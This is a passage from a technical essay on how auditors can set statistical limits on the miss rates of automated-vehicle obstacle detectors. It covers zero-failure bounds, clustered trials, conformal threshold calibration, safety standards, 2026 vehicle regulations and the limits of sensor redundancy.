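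The same problem arises when an auditor tests many classes. If a detector misses 1% of the objects in each of 20 classes, there is a 63% chance that at least one class will have no misses in 300 trials and be given a limit below its true miss rate. To be 95% confident that all 20 limits hold, the auditor can allow each class a 0.25% chance of error, a twentieth of the permitted 5%. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.0025 gives about 600 trials without a miss per class, or 12,000 in all. Three hundred per class are enough if the auditor decides beforehand to reject the whole claim after a single miss in any class. A false claim then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, because at least one class with a miss rate above 1% would have to pass its own test.

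An upper limit is a poor basis for choosing between detectors. Suppose one detector missed none of 300 obstacles and another missed 15 of 3,000. Their upper limits are 1.0% and 0.8%, which favours the second, but the first may well be better and have a higher limit only because its test was shorter. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits can lead to poor choices like this when people use them in later decisions. They prefer estimates that combine the test with earlier knowledge. For a detector, that knowledge could include results from similar models on similar roads, and the auditor would have to justify the choice.

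### Twenty-five misses in 179

In the street test described earlier, Grounding DINO missed 25 of 179 obstacles, or 14%. A common formula for the 95% interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and z = 1.96. It gives a range of about 10% to 20%.

That range is too narrow if several images show the same scene, because images from one drive share the light, the road surface and often the object. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in certain scenes, so 20 objects in one scene are closer to one trial than to 20. If each scene supplies m images and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same scene, n images are worth about

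n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five images per scene and a correlation of 0.5, the 179 images would be worth about 60, and the interval would widen to between 7% and 25%. For the same reason, 300 clean frames from one approach to a mattress do not support a limit of 1%.

### Sampling kinds of object

To support a claim about kinds of object that were not tested, the auditor has to define a population of hazards and draw kinds of object from it at random. Even if the detector misses nothing in ten thousand trials with mattresses, ladders and traffic cones, those trials are no evidence of how often it misses a fallen solar panel.

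Suppose the auditor draws 60 kinds of object and films 30 approaches to each. A kind fails if the detector misses the object in any of the 30. If no kind fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on the share of failing kinds in the population. If three kinds fail, the limit is 12%. The 30 approaches must also be enough to expose a bad kind. A kind that the detector misses 10% of the time has a 4% chance of passing. The limit on the share of kinds with a miss rate of 10% or more is therefore slightly higher, at 5.1%.

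These 1,800 approaches set an upper limit of about 5% on the average miss rate over all kinds, no better than a single approach to each of the 60 objects would. The detector might report 95% of kinds every time and the rest never, and more approaches to the same 60 objects could not rule this out. If the auditor drew a kind at random for each of the 1,800 approaches, the limit would fall to 0.17%. Repeated approaches are useful when the auditor wants to know which kinds the detector misses. Each approach should also use a new place, because position strongly affects misses.

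Someone has to decide which objects belong in the population. A developer has an incentive to leave out objects its detector misses, and even an honest developer's list will tend to contain the objects its engineers thought of during training. Road crews' logs, insurance claims and police reports are more independent sources. A regulator could combine them into one list, and the auditor could draw from it after the developer has submitted the configuration's fingerprints.

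How objects are divided into kinds matters too. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes a traffic-sign detector whose developers had too few pictures of warning signs for particular wild animals, so they merged these signs into one class to balance the data. This may be reasonable for training, but in a random draw of kinds, several rare signs would count as one kind.

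A log can also be used to estimate how often new kinds of object will appear. Suppose road crews recorded 2,000 objects, of which 60 were the only one of their kind. A record picked at random then has a 3% chance (60/2,000) of being the only one of its kind, so about 3% of the next objects on the road should belong to kinds that aren't in the log. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. It assumes that the mix of objects on the road stays the same, and it doesn't account for objects that crews don't record.

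### Weighting misses by distance, speed and consequence

A miss matters more when the car is moving fast, the object is close and the victim is a person. Hawkins shows how a developer can build speed and distance into a requirement. In the example, engineers first determine how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then derive a requirement for the detector from that limit, the number of signs on the road, the camera's frame rate, the car's top speed and its worst-case braking. The detector must correctly locate a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands on the car's planned path within 80 metres.

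A detector can meet the 95% per-frame requirement and still miss some signs entirely. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector that met the requirement would miss a sign in five consecutive frames about three times in ten million. But a detector that reports the same 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never reports the twentieth also reaches 95%. The requirement should therefore also limit the share of signs that the detector fails to report in enough frames for the car to stop. Hawkins notes that the system's architect can specify how many frames are enough.

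In the example, the frame requirement then becomes a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Hawkins adds that the developer must justify this figure against the original requirements, which could be difficult. A detector that finds only 90% of the signs and raises no false alarms has an AP of 0.90, but it falls short of 95% on the same frames.

Another approach is to calculate what each late report would cost. Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), needs half a second before it starts to brake, and then slows by 7 metres per second squared. If the detector first reports an obstacle d metres ahead, the car covers 10 metres before braking and reaches the obstacle at a speed of

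v = √(400 − 14(d − 10))

The vehicle stops in time if d is at least 39 metres. Collision energy rises with the square of the speed, so one possible weight is the squared impact speed divided by the squared speed without braking.

| First report | Speed at impact | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60 metres ahead | no impact | 0 |
| 35 metres ahead | 25 km/h | 0.13 |
| 20 metres ahead | 58 km/h | 0.65 |
| never | 72 km/h | 1.00 |

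Suppose one detector never reports 2 of 100 obstacles and reports the rest early, while another reports 10 of the 100 at 35 metres and the rest early. If we count the obstacles each detector reports too late to stop or never reports, the second is five times as bad. But the weights add up to 2 for the first detector and 1.25 for the second, so the second is better by total weight.

The auditor can multiply each weight by a second one for how serious a miss would be, high for a child and close to zero for a plastic bag. Setting these second weights is a moral and legal judgement. The developer should publish them before the test so that it cannot choose them afterwards to favour its detector. Uneven weights also make the result less certain. If 10 children among 1,000 obstacles carry half the total weight, half the score depends on 10 trials. The auditor should therefore report the unweighted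 counts next to any weighted score.

### Choosing a threshold to meet a target

The tests so far measure a detector whose threshold is already set. With conformal risk control, the developer chooses the threshold to keep the expected miss rate below a target. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced the method for any loss that moves in only one direction as a setting increases. The miss rate qualifies because raising the confidence threshold never lowers it.

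The developer runs the detector on n labelled approaches, the calibration set, and counts the misses at each threshold. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With 999 approaches and a target of 5%, the threshold may cause at most 49 misses. The added 1 covers the worst case for the next approach. The method works with any detector, however badly its confidence scores match reality.

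The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected, so the miss rate with one particular set can be higher. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes another algorithm, which gives a limit that holds with a stated confidence. It ranks the scores of held-out examples and uses one of them as the threshold. In the simplest case, the threshold is the lowest score among 300 real obstacles. The miss rate at that threshold is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as the rule of three.

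Some conformal guarantees for detectors do not count missed objects. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), these guarantees count them only if the developer calibrates the confidence threshold against recall or enlarges the detector's boxes until they cover the missed objects. Enlarging boxes fails when an image has no box to enlarge, which is why two of three pretrained detectors in a study of railway signals could not meet the target. Similarly, if 8% of obstacles get no box at any confidence, no threshold will bring the miss rate down to 5%.

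An auditor should also ask how many false alarms come with the guarantee. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to two successive detection steps, each with its own setting. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that the results for this extended method include the number of boxes it keeps but not the number of false positives.

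All these guarantees assume that the calibration images and those in use are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A change in the weather is enough to break this assumption. Suppose 90% of the calibration approaches are in clear weather, with a miss rate of 1%, and 10% are in fog, with a miss rate of 41%, so the average miss rate is 5%. In a month when half the approaches are in fog, the same threshold has a miss rate of 21%.

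An unlisted object breaks the assumption in the same way unless its kind comes from the same population as the calibration objects. The developer therefore needs a random sample of kinds, as for an ordinary test. *Conformal Risk Control* includes extensions for changing data, but a developer cannot describe in advance a change towards objects nobody anticipated.

### What the standards ask for

Under the main industry standards, the developer chooses the permitted miss rate and has to justify it. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a detector that misses a mattress even though the camera is working perfectly. Under this standard, the developer has to look for hazardous situations, including unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Hawkins names ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, which deals with faults, as a basis for the analysis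 that determines how many missed stop signs are permitted.

ISO/PAS 8800 is specifically about AI. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Hawkins restates its requirements for evidence:

- Every test case needs criteria for passing and failing.
- The developer must evaluate differences between the development environment and the hardware in the vehicle.
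- If the AI system meets its requirements for only part of its possible inputs, the developer must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

A developer who has tested only listed hazards should report having no evidence that the system meets its safety requirements for unlisted objects. The figures of 95% of frames and an AP of 0.90 come from Hawkins's example, and another developer would have to derive its own.

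UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard sets out what the argument must address, including perception and machine learning, and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a minimum score for detectors.

### Vehicle rules in late 2026

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that identical rules fall under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this.

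The version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance continuously. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the draft by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case central to it. Authorities would judge whether simulations and test environments are suitable, and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. So the manufacturer would propose and defend a miss rate for perception, and the authority would decide whether the evidence is good enough. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site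 that indexes such documents, lists draft guidance on evidence and safety-case structure for the forum's November session.

The EU approves fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), but only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. The Commission set out to lift this limit in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), starting with automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h.

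The regulation's tests use a "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, so the system's ability partly determines how hard the test is. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can add scenarios. The regulation also requires the car to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path, whatever their size.

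One of the tests puts the object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or on a ramp. Even after eight successful stops, the miss rate could still be as high as 31% (calculated with the exact formula, because the 3/n approximation is poor for so few trials). The test can catch a bad system, but evidence of a low miss rate has to come from the manufacturer's own trials.

The EU AI Act applies to cars mostly through other laws. Under the Act's scope as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 and, in limited cases, three articles on testing apply to high-risk systems in products under Section B of Annex I, which includes type-approved motor vehicles. The Act's requirements on accuracy and risk management therefore do not bind a car's detector directly. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* shows that several of the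 articles that do apply amend vehicle laws so that the Commission takes the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so no authority approves a car model, or its detector, before sale. The UN vote alone does not change this. In October 2026, the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, submitted a document on automated driving to a UN working group. The document's possible chapters include the safety case, verification and continuous monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

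### A safety argument for unlisted objects

One possible safety claim is that a car will stop for stationary objects missing from its class list when driving in daylight on dry motorways at up to 72 km/h. The table lists the evidence each step of this claim would need and the closest published evidence.

| Step | Evidence needed | Nearest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hazard log represents what the car will meet | combined records from road crews, insurers and police | collections of obstacle images and hazard videos, none a random sample |
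| 2. The detector reports the object, under any name, at least 39 metres ahead | 300 approaches without a miss, each with a new kind of object and place drawn at random | Grounding DINO missed 25 of 179 obstacles in still images |
| 3. The car brakes whatever name the object gets | replays of recorded drives with changed names | in the Tempe crash, the planning software failed this step |
| 4. False alarms are rare enough to leave the braking switched on | false alarms per hour of ordinary driving | more than ten false boxes per image for Grounding DINO, probably an overstatement |
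| 5. The car contains the tested detector | matching fingerprints and a rerun on the production unit | available to any developer who keeps the records |

Suppose a developer completes every step without a failure. The 300 approaches support a miss rate below 1% for objects like those in the log. If the developer estimates from the log that about 3% of future objects will be of kinds it doesn't contain, and cautiously assumes that the detector misses all of these, the overall miss rate is at most 0.97 × 1% + 3%, or about 4%. At that rate, a detector in a fleet that encounters 2,000 objects a year, counting both groups, would fail to report up to about 80 of them in time.

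Ten times as many approaches would lower the total only to 3.1%, so after the first few hundred approaches, improving the log helps more than extending the test. The developer could also test odd objects built for the purpose, to show that the detector does not miss every unfamiliar kind. Success would suggest that the 3% is too pessimistic, but it would not give a new limit, because the objects are not a random sample of those on the road.

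On present evidence, the argument fails at the second step. The detector gets many frames per approach, so a 14% miss rate in single images does not mean that it misses 14% of approaches, but 14% is still far above 1%.

### Does a second sensor make these limits unnecessary?

Engineers can object that a camera never works alone, so only the miss rate of the whole car matters. If the detector misses a mattress, a lidar may still find it. In principle, they are right. If a car using all its sensors stops for every one of 3,000 randomly drawn obstacles, the auditor can put an upper limit of 0.1% on the car's miss rate and needs no separate figure for the camera.

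Few developers can afford 3,000 physical approaches after every software update, so it is tempting to estimate how often both sensors miss an obstacle by multiplying their individual miss rates. This calculation uses the component rates that, according to the objection, are unnecessary, and it is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. If the camera misses 4% of obstacles and the lidar misses 5%, the product is 0.2%, but those two rates alone are compatible with a shared miss rate anywhere from 0% to 4%.

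Sensors are likely to share some failures, because a low, flat object is hard for both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 obstacles are of this kind:

| Obstacles | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Expected shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 low and flat | 30 | 40 | 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 |
| 900 others | 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 50 | about 12 |

Multiplying the overall rates predicts two shared misses instead of 12, even though the sensors are independent within each group. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits makes the result even more pessimistic. But when failures share causes, the product can be too optimistic.

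An auditor should therefore run all the sensors on the same obstacles and record which ones each sensor missed. Hawkins's example treats redundancy similarly, giving the sign detector its own requirements even though the vehicle has several parallel channels of information.

Redundant sensors also cannot correct a fault in the software they share, as in the Tempe crash. A better backup has its own path from sensor to brake, like Volvo's emergency braking system.
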